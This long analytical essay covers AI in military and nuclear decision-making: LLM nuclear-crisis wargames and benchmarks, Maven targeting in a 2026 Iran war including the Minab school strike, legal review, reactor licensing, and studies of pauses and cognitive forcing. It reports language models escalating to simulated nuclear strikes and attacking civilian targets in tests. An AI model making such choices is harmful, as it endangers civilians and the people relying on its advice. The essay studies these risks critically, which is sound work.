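A long list also makes the top option look better than it is. Suppose software scores plans out of 100, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points. If three plans are equally good, the highest score will be about 8 points too high on average. With 300 such plans, it will be about 29 points too high. Decision analysts call this the "optimizer's curse". A wider search may still find a better plan, but the top score becomes less trustworthy as the list grows.

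In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of AI tool, which identified objects, matched weapons to them and drafted courses of action. One captain said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that a tasking used to take the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with AI they completed five or six in that time. The team therefore used the time it saved to do more taskings, at about ten minutes each, rather than to think longer about each one.

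Ohlund said the computers were meant to help staff give commanders a "menu of decisions" faster than ever. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes another DASH trial, which collected data on operators' workload. An Air Force researcher said that well-designed tools can free up mental capacity, but Edwards reports no results on whether commanders chose better.

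### Nuclear crises between language models

The DASH tools helped people plan how to carry out a mission. Other researchers have studied whether language models would choose to escalate a conflict, usually by having them play the leaders of rival countries. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself.

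Every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these actions from −95 to 1,000 but didn't show the models the scores. The rules rewarded escalation up to a point, because the side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

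Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the results were:

| Model | Wins in open-ended games | Wins in games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
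| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

GPT-5.2 escalated far more in games with a deadline than in open-ended games. Its median peak escalation level was 175 in open-ended games, which corresponds to moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, the median was 900, between threatening to destroy major cities and giving a final warning. It reached or passed the level of a limited nuclear strike in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline.

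Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell in games with a deadline because GPT-5.2 no longer showed restraint. Claude Sonnet 4 won all three of its open-ended games against GPT-5.2 and lost all three with a deadline. Its own play did not become more cautious, since its median peak stayed at about 850 in both kinds of game. In one of the games it lost, it was well ahead with one turn left and treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness.

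GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, but it reached that outcome twice because the game sometimes replaced a nuclear move with a more extreme one to simulate accidents. Gemini 3 Flash chose all-out nuclear war once. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, but no model used one, even when losing.

The number of games is small. A rough calculation that treats the games as independent gives about a 6% chance of a swing as large as GPT-5.2's if the type of game made no difference, and the same chance for Claude Sonnet 4's. The two swings are not separate evidence, because GPT-5.2's wins over Claude Sonnet 4 account for part of both.

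### A deadline in the story

The deadline was part of the story, backed by a rule about when the game would end. The models went through the same steps each turn whether the game would last 12 turns or 40, so the deadline did not give them less time to think. Payne's results therefore show how models may behave when they read that restraint will soon mean defeat, but they are not evidence about what happens when a person or a machine has to think faster.

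The two groups of games also had different scenarios. The open-ended games were about keeping allies' confidence and a rising power challenging a declining one. One scenario with a deadline stated that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another stated that defeat would destroy the government and that players must consider every option. These texts gave the models strong reasons to escalate besides the deadline.

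Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario, but thinks the consistent changes in behaviour point to timing. The rare-minerals race offers some support, because it had a deadline but did not threaten the country's survival. GPT-5.2 still peaked between 450 and 725 in its two games and won both, whereas its peaks in open-ended games ranged from 125 to 450. However, the minerals were a winner-takes-all prize, which also made a narrow defeat worse. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would be a much better test.

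If Payne is right about timing, how officials describe a crisis could change the advice they get from AI. A planner who writes that the president must decide by noon might receive more aggressive options than one who leaves out the deadline. This is a conjecture, because the models in these games were playing leaders who wanted to win, not advising someone else.

### The same question asked five times

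*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wording more directly by changing sentences within the same scenario. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, recommended a course of action from a fixed list. The researchers varied which country the models were advising and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

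In the crisis scenarios, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, and actual use in less than 2%. In Payne's games, at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike 95% of the time. The scenario and game figures measure different things, since a game gives players many chances to reach that level, and Payne's rules rewarded them for escalating.

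Some crisis questions had added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. These sentences raised the share of answers recommending nuclear threats or use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but had no clear effect on the other five models. The small rise for GPT-5.2 suggests that frightening language alone did not cause its large change in Payne's games. The deadline or the rules may have mattered more, but Jensen and colleagues did not test a deadline.

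The models often gave different answers to the same question, which is a more immediate problem for anyone seeking advice. All five of a model's answers matched for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. A president who asked only once would not see this variation. Because the answers take so little time, staff could ask repeatedly and report the full range, which they could hardly do with human planning teams. But consistency would not prove that the advice was good. Gemini was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

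The country being advised affected the recommendations more than the added sentences did. Nuclear threats or use made up 31% of recommendations to North Korea and 10% of those to the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy. In a smaller check, for example, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

Jensen and colleagues did not put the questions to human experts, so their results can't show whether people would have been more cautious or more consistent than the models. The fixed lists of options also left out asking for more information, consulting allies and sending a private signal, which are some of the main reasons to wait before an irreversible choice. The benchmark can therefore show that a model prefers restraint to force, but not whether it recognises when a leader should find out more first.

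The language of the question can also affect what a model recommends. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same game and history of moves, and varied only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Touchent used a game partly because several models refused to answer direct questions about launching a nuclear strike. A model's moves in a game may therefore be a poor guide to what it would tell an official who asked directly.

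### Making the models more cautious

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) argues that users can prevent much of this escalation with simple changes. Elbaum and Panter adapted a game in which a language model runs eight countries over 14 simulated days. The game comes from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), where all five models tested showed some escalation. Elbaum and Panter chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain.

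With the original settings, the average escalation score was 6.37. Elbaum and Panter reduced the score by 48% by lowering the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its output is, from 1 to almost 0. In other runs, they kept the temperature at 1 and told the model to write private notes before acting. Notes on balancing its aims against the risk of unwanted reactions reduced the score by 28%, and notes on how to de-escalate reduced it by 57%. With the de-escalation notes, the model took no nuclear actions.

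Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results are good evidence that careless set-up makes some models look worse than they need to. But they ran each version only ten times, on one model. They did not measure how well the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every threat would have scored very well. A low temperature setting can also hide uncertainty, because a model that would otherwise give several different answers may keep repeating one of them.

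The subject of the notes probably mattered more than the pause to think. Notes about risk in general had half the effect of notes about de-escalation. Payne's models also wrote assessments and forecasts every turn but still escalated. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a study by Xu and colleagues in which stronger reasoning did not stop models from making catastrophic choices. Whoever writes the instructions can make the advice more cautious or more aggressive, so a leader needs to know what those instructions are.

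Not every game leads to escalation. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. They expected escalation because of the work by Rivera and Payne. In the first version, the countries avoided war but staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the countries avoided both war and demonstrations. The rules, roles and wording seem to matter so much that a result from one game is weak evidence of how a model would behave in another.

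### Games with people in them

An article on the defence website War on the Rocks describes wargames as a way to draw out and study human judgement, which games between models cannot do. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how models and national security experts responded to the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. No participant had to decide what to do with a model's advice.

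*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop held by the European Leadership Network, a group of current and former leaders and officials. Participants, including former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers, worked in groups through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. In the first round, they had intelligence updates and diplomatic options. The second added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption. In the third, software also warned them where bias might enter their decisions, without recommending what to do.

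Participants tended to accept the AI's output when it matched what they already believed and to set it aside when it did not. One said it "confirmed what we were already thinking". Few groups could say when users would stop to ask what the system assumed or how they would detect a mistake. This pattern fits the earlier experiments in which people under time pressure stayed close to whichever answer came first, though it looks different from overreliance. People who have already formed a view may use AI to defend it.

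Participants also thought that AI could set the pace of a meeting, because people turn their attention to each new forecast or warning. A cabinet with two full days to deliberate might spend much of that time reacting to these updates. Participants added that groups find it hard to reopen a question after even a provisional agreement, and that fear of acting too late can keep them from considering options that would give them more time.

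These warnings are plausible, but the workshop is weak evidence for them. Pogrebna and Paul give no counts of decisions, and they mix what participants did with what participants imagined leaders would do. Every group played the rounds in the same order, so practice could explain any change between rounds. Pogrebna and Paul also do not report whether the software's warnings led to better decisions, and they did not vary how much time the groups had.

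Larger human wargames have tended to address other questions. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a crisis game with 580 players to study how emerging technologies and uncertainty affect the risk of nuclear escalation. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent how wargames can map AI nuclear dangers* calls for more experimental games that show how AI influences real people making hard decisions.

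Nobody seems to have published a game that presents officials with the same crisis and the same AI-written options, but gives some groups two hours to decide and others two days. Other groups could receive options from human staff, to separate the effect of time from the effect of the AI. Such a game would be expensive because each group would produce only one final decision, so the organisers would need many groups to distinguish the effect of time from ordinary disagreement between groups.

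## AI in use: strike planning in the Iran war, legal review and nuclear licensing

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and US officers used AI to help choose thousands of targets. Their main tool was the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Most of these decisions were about which building or launcher to hit, not whether to go to war, but a missile strike is irreversible whoever orders it. The war is therefore the best evidence so far of how a large organisation uses the time it gains from faster staff work.

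### From detection to strike

Project Maven began in 2017, when the US military had far more drone video than people to watch it. In a *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, recalls analysts who spent sixteen-hour days looking for small anomalies. Maven has since grown into a platform that covers most of the work between spotting a target and attacking it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, follows a target through the system.

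The software first combines data. In 2024, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Computer-vision models then search drone and satellite images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst checks what the models have marked, which is the first chance for a person to catch a mistake.

Next, the user selects the target, and the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, ranked by factors such as how soon they could strike, how far away they are and how much fuel they need. The same map shows friendly forces and civilian populations. The user picks a weapon, orders the strike and watches the result through drones or satellites. The user has a second chance to stop when picking the weapon and ordering the strike. Staff used to need eight or nine separate systems for this process.

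Since late 2024 the platform has also used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can ask for a list of radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, ranked by importance. After an attack, the system can read damage reports and produce new lists within minutes. The Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and surveillance, and has turned to other suppliers.

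The analyst and the officer check for different mistakes. The analyst confirms that the yellow box contains a missile launcher and not a lorry, while the officer decides whether to hit it and with what. Either could approve a building without asking how old its file is. CSIS does not mention a lawyer in this sequence. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* says that analysts still verify intelligence, legal teams review strikes and commanders decide, and cites Army doctrine that gives commanders the final approval. The doctrine does not set how long they spend on a strike.

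CSIS argues that Maven speeds up targeting without loss of rigour because it makes the labels quick and simple to check. That is plausible for labels, but CSIS gives no error rates to support it.

### More judgement or more targets

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven.

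Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Suppose a target once took 100 hours of work. Software that did all the gathering would still leave 3 hours of analysis. But if 20 people do the work of 2,000, they have only one hour per target, so they must have cut the time spent on analysis by at least two-thirds.

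The figure from the war leads to the opposite conclusion. If the same number of people handled ten times as many targets, each target got 10 hours, which leaves room for three times as much analysis as before. Both results are rough, because Cukor was speaking loosely, the corps' 20 people may have relied on analysts elsewhere, and CSIS does not report how many people worked on the first day's targets. Still, the calculations show that AI could have given officers more time per target even while they struck many more.

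Commanders clearly used at least part of the time they saved to strike more targets. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 325 a day after the first. The first day's total averages one target every 86 seconds, but many people worked at once and planners had prepared some of the targets years before, so nobody had to judge each one that quickly. The crew in the DASH trials also used the time it saved to take on more work.

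There is a military case for using the time this way. According to Klare, US officials told reporters that selecting new targets quickly let them disable Iranian forces and stop them from recovering. A mobile launcher may drive away within minutes, and destroying it can save the people its missile would have killed. Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led Central Command, told the military news site Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people can. The argument for speed is weaker for a fixed building that planners have had on file for years.

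The Pentagon's January AI strategy also favours speed. It set up seven "pacesetting" projects, including a simulator for developing tactics and GenAI.mil, which gives more than 1.2 million users access to commercial AI models. When Stanley reported on progress to Congress in May, he listed the 13,000 targets, a fourfold rise in users and targeting timelines cut "from days into seconds". He gave no figures for mistaken strikes or for the time officers spent on each target, so his results would not show whether commanders used the software to check more carefully.

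Human Rights Watch objects in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that the strategy apparently removed a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in using autonomous weapons. But in July, Axios still described that requirement as Pentagon policy in *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that three strikes hit the compound during lessons. The principal reportedly moved the pupils to a prayer room after the first strike, and the second hit that room. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), a group of senators cited a reported toll of at least 175 people, including about 120 children. Iranian state media reported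 182 deaths, 168 of them children.

The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the school strike. The building had once belonged to the Iranian naval base next door. By 2016 it appeared to be a school behind its own wall, according to Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. Officers at Central Command set the coordinates using old Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data that still labeled the building as part of the base. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

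The evidence for haste comes mainly from CNN. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings in their databases that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that bypassing the warnings contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes these as repeated warnings to verify the old intelligence again. The sources are anonymous and the Pentagon has not confirmed their account, but it fits the preliminary investigation's findings about the data.

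The case that AI caused the mistake is weaker. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be responsible and blamed "human error in wartime". The Washington Post (2026) also reported a probable intelligence error on the target list. Klare describes the list as AI-generated and says it had too little human supervision, though he calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Senator Kaine, by contrast, refers in a letter to preselected lists of verified targets (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026), which suggests that people had approved the site earlier. The two descriptions may overlap, because a former senior defence official said the intelligence agencies build their target databases on Maven. The software could have held the faulty record and passed it on quickly without choosing the target.

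If CNN's sources are right, people overrode a correct warning in the databases because they were in a hurry, which is the reverse of automation bias. Better software might have prevented the strike, since it can match a 2019 note to a target file in seconds.

Having years to correct the file had not protected the school either. It had been there for about ten years, and an analyst had recorded the change seven years before the attack. The same former official said that planners may not recheck a target set years in advance until someone considers striking it. The check just before the attack was therefore the last chance to use what the analyst had learned, and commanders reportedly skipped it. Removing every site with an out-of-date file from the first day's list would have delayed those strikes without holding up the rest of the campaign. Some people and equipment might have left the naval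 base in the meantime, but the building would have remained.

The US military made a similar mistake without AI in May 1999, when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia and killed three people. CIA officers had located the wrong building while looking for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have caught the error still listed the embassy at its old address. One intelligence officer raised doubts with colleagues before the attack, but it went ahead. AI may change how many target files with errors like these a command can act on in a day.

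Commanders who were still bombing Iran could have learned from the Minab strike. Cohen's sources said that Central Command restricted access to interviews with those involved, and that by early July leaders had not ordered the in-depth review that the DIA usually does after a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that an independent investigation had replaced that review and needed more time because the failures went back years. PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab* (2026) comes from Iranian state television and is weak evidence on its own, but its headline finding agrees with the official's description. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that advisers to Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had told staff not to expect the report to be published before the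 elections on 3 November.

The Pentagon had also moved officers out of its work on preventing civilian harm. In May, Senator Mark Kelly asked Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, whether he would bring some of them back if the investigation found an error in the targeting process. Cooper called the question hypothetical, The New York Times reported. Those officers' job was to ask the kind of question that nobody seems to have pressed about Minab, so software that speeds up planning does not replace them.

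### How long people look at each target

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They probably spoke at the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission, a House of Representatives body, heard from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and an ethicist. It listed no Pentagon witness, so nobody there could say how long officers spend on a target.

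Pentagon leaders have answered such criticism mostly by describing the benefits. Cooper said in March that AI helps leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Stanley wrote of tools that "amplify human judgment". Lee (2026) reports in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* that when senators questioned Hegseth in the spring, he said the United States "absolutely" had to stay ahead and named "targeting cycles" among the gains. Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, said he was confident a human was in the loop. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguishes AI that supports an attack from AI that controls it.

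These answers don't address the witnesses' worry that a person with full authority to reject a target may not have time to find a reason to do so. In discussing the first day's 1,000 targets, Just Security raised the open question of how much scrutiny each could realistically have received.

The only detailed public claims about review times come from Israel's war in Gaza. In an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine, Yuval Abraham reported that officers approved each of Lavender's suggestions in about 20 seconds. He spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with the system. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and one recalled adding only a stamp of approval. They also said the army knew from a sample that the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

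At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve the entire list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the 10% error rate held throughout, about 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake. A quick check of the target's sex would catch a woman the system had wrongly marked, but not a policeman or aid worker whose phone habits resembled a fighter's.

The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, since officers under pressure may reduce a required examination to a glance. The 20 seconds may also cover only one step, with other officers checking the location and expected civilian deaths later. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without records of how long each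 step took. An expert quoted by Common Dreams (2026) in March asserted that the same systems were now in use over Iran, but the claims about Gaza do not show how anyone reviewed targets in Iran.

### Legal review

A military lawyer weighs the likely civilian deaths and asks how carefully the attackers have checked that the target is military. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions.

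Faster software may make this duty stricter. Comparing 1,000 old target files with this week's satellite images would once have taken a staff weeks, and a commander could fairly have said that it was not feasible before an attack. If software can do it in an hour, the commander can no longer say so. On this reading, a command that uses AI to generate many more targets without also increasing its checks is in a worse legal position than one without AI.

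Little is publicly known about how widely software is used in legal review. Stanley told Congress that the Pentagon had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents, and that some provide "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict" in place of printed manuals. He did not say whether any of them assess particular strikes. CSIS describes a Maven feature that uses a language model to search the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what part AI played in "making legal determinations" during the war, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). Looking up a rule is much safer to automate than applying it, because a lawyer can check the quotation against the text.

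Few tests examine how models handle the law of war, and most use older models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 choose targets in 90 simulated conflicts. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The models also accepted more civilian harm in later turns, which is a bad sign for a tool that would advise throughout a long campaign.

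Models do better when a request is openly illegal. In 2025, John Mavi and colleagues tested eight models with requests that plainly violated international humanitarian law. Most refused, though some explained their refusals poorly. But a commander who relies on legal software is unlikely to ask openly for a war crime. The more likely danger is a lawful-sounding request based on a false fact, such as an order to strike a naval building that is now a school. If the target file still lists the building as naval, a model could apply every rule correctly and still approve the attack. Neither test compared models with military lawyers or measured whether models detect outdated files.

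The hours a lawyer spent on review were useful partly because they gave someone outside the planning team a reason to ask for more time. Legal reviewers ordinarily ask when anyone last looked at a building, and in the case of Minab the answer would have been alarming. A lawyer can also refuse to sign until someone replies. Software can generate the same question automatically, but a warning on a screen is easier to dismiss than a colonel asking in person, and commanders reportedly bypassed automatic warnings before the Minab strike.

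Legal delay has had drawbacks too. On the first night of the war in Afghanistan in October 2001, an American drone followed a convoy believed to carry Mullah Omar, the leader of the Taliban. The journalist Seymour Hersh reported in The New Yorker that General Tommy Franks did not let it fire because his legal adviser objected. Omar escaped and lived until 2013. Later accounts differ on who held up the strike and why, and nobody knows how many civilians the strike would have killed. Faster legal advice might have helped, provided the lawyer remained free to say no.

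### Licensing nuclear reactors

Nuclear licensing is a much slower, civil example of the same change. A company that wants to build a reactor in the United States must persuade the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the design is safe. The NRC can suspend a licence after granting it, but a serious accident is irreversible. The reactor company NuScale submitted about 12,000 pages for its first design, and the NRC's technical review ran from March 2017 to August 2020.

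In July 2025 Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, announced that they would use AI to draft the engineering and safety reports that applicants need for nuclear licences. The software assembles the reports from existing technical documents, and engineers then check and correct them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also has reason to want such tools, because President Trump ordered it in May 2025 to decide on new reactors within 18 months. It had already planned in 2023 to try AI in its own work and to prepare its staff to judge AI that companies use in nuclear plants.

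Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf object to using AI to draft nuclear licensing documents. Their report, *Fission for Algorithms*, was published in November 2025 by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They argue that language models make mistakes in fluent prose, and that small mistakes in a nuclear plant can combine into an accident. Khlaaf also told the news site 404 Media that licensing is a process, not a set of documents. Engineers find hazards while they work out how to justify a design, so a company that gets a finished justification from software may never do that thinking.

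This is a strong objection to having AI write the safety argument, but a weaker one to having it format tables, find earlier rulings or check that page 300 agrees with page 9,000. People do such work badly when they are tired, and it teaches them little about the reactor. However, an applicant in a hurry will not always keep the two kinds of work separate.

NuScale's application shows that a second group of engineers can find a flaw the first group missed. In March 2020, three years into the review, the NRC's independent advisory committee identified a possible flaw in the emergency cooling, the magazine Science reported. The cooling water contained boron, which restrains the nuclear reaction. Steam would leave the boron behind, so the water that condensed from it and flowed back to the core might contain too little, and the reaction could restart. NuScale changed the design. The company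 had already submitted thousands of pages in support of a design that still had the flaw, and it took people with no stake in the project to find it. The committee may not have needed three years to do so, and a capable model might have found the flaw in a day.

If AI takes over the clerical work and the NRC uses the full 18 months the order allows, its engineers gain months for questions like the one about boron. But the order sets no minimum, so applicants could press for approval as soon as the software has finished. And if companies draft applications with the same models the NRC uses to review them, both might miss the same problems.

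### What outsiders cannot check

Secrecy makes it hard to judge any of the military cases. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that the committee's leaders did not know how the Pentagon was using AI against Iran. The Pentagon may not always know either. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* recounts that, when asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that reportedly involved AI and killed civilians, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had played a part. If a command keeps no record of which suggestions came from software, investigators cannot trace a mistake to those suggestions.

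Many of the available numbers come from people with a financial or professional stake in the systems. CSIS relied partly on unpublished Palantir documents. It estimated that Maven had about 80,000 users by taking an earlier count and applying Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Stanley told Congress in May that the number was just over 50,000. The gap may reflect different ways of counting, but it is a reason to be careful with Palantir's other claims about growth and speed. Critics rely heavily on anonymous officers, who may have their own quarrels with their commanders.

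There is no count of mistaken strikes in the Iran war from which to calculate an error rate, and no similar campaign planned by hand to compare it with. Cooper acknowledged in May that the Pentagon had not investigated reports of strikes on 22 schools and several hospitals in Iran, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Gillibrand Presses The Pentagon On Cost Of Iran War* (2026). A count alone would not show whether the software affected officers' judgment, since more targets would produce more mistakes even if officers judged each one slightly better than before. A fair test would compare commands that used the software heavily with commands that did not, looking at the share of targets that turned out to be wrong and the time spent checking them.

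Almost all of this evidence also concerns officers who choose targets in a war that someone else started. Kennedy's decision in 1962 was more like the decision to attack Iran than like anything Maven's users did on the first morning. Stanley wrote that the system gives the president and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs the same picture as the operators in the field, but did not say whether it shortened the discussions that led to the war.

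## Tests of mandatory pauses and checks

A mandatory pause is a minimum interval, fixed in advance, that must pass before anyone may act on a choice. Cognitive forcing is a step that makes people think for themselves before they see or accept advice. Researchers have tested both on people who get advice from AI, mostly with pauses of a few seconds. The evidence on longer pauses, and on checks where lives are at stake, comes from gun laws, operating theatres and stock exchanges, and does not involve AI.

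### Ten seconds to reconsider

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested a pause meant for people who trust an AI too much. Volunteers answered 30 two-option school science questions. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then made a final choice. After learning which answer was right, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In one group of 30, anyone whose last rating was 9 or 10 had to wait ten seconds before making their next final choice.

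At those moments of high trust, the pause reduced overreliance and raised accuracy, compared with a group that never had to wait. Srinivasan and Thomason report the sizes of these effects only in a chart. The figures in their abstract, up to 38% less misplaced reliance and 20% better accuracy, come from their experiments on explanations, not from the pause. The result is good evidence that a pause helps, but weak evidence of how much.

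These volunteers had already committed to their own answer, so they could use the ten seconds to compare two answers. A leader who has only read a recommendation has no other answer to compare it with.

There is better evidence for showing people objections than for making them pause in silence. In another experiment, Srinivasan and Thomason had the AI add reasons why its answer might be wrong. When these appeared only at moments of high trust, overreliance fell by 10% to 23%, including among doctors making diagnoses. Showing the reasons every time helped less, apparently because people stopped reading them. When the AI was overconfident, people who saw them every time did worse than if they had seen none.

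The effect of a pause also depends on what people think they are waiting for. A ten-second message that the AI was thinking, shown before its advice, did not help people who trusted it too little. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 people the same chatbot with different delays. Those who waited 2 seconds for each reply rated the replies as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited 9 or 20 seconds did. Many took the delay as a sign of deliberation. A cabinet that waits two days for software to finish an options paper could likewise trust the paper more because of the wait, without having thought about it.

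### The first forcing steps for AI advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. The technique comes from medicine, where it takes the form of checklists, diagnostic time-outs or requests to rule out an alternative. Their 199 volunteers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some volunteers saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to ask for the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

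When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people who saw its advice immediately followed it 64% of the time, and people with a forcing step followed it 48% of the time. The three forcing steps did not differ clearly, so a plain wait did about as well as answering first. On the same questions, people without AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% for people with a forcing step and 8% for those who saw the advice immediately, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

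Across all the questions, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with a forcing step and 56% without one. For the totals to be so close, the forcing steps must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the averages puts their accuracy on those questions at 67%, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice immediately.

On these numbers, forcing produces more right answers only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time, and current systems are wrong less often than that on many tasks. But if following bad advice does four times as much harm as rejecting good advice, as in the earlier example of a strike on a threat that may not exist, forcing is worthwhile once the AI is wrong more than about 6% of the time. A step that would only annoy people in everyday work can therefore make sense before an irreversible choice.

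*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing people to pause or check makes them use less of the AI's correct advice. It argues that people accept advice unchecked when checking takes more effort than it seems worth. This suggests making checks easy as well as compulsory. A minister is more likely to question an estimate of civilian deaths if the satellite image and its date are on the same page.

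Forcing also helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition. Among those with a low need, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Participants also disliked the forcing steps, according to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*. The article quotes a researcher who expects doctors and lawyers to tolerate these steps more readily than consumers do.

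### Waiting compared with thinking

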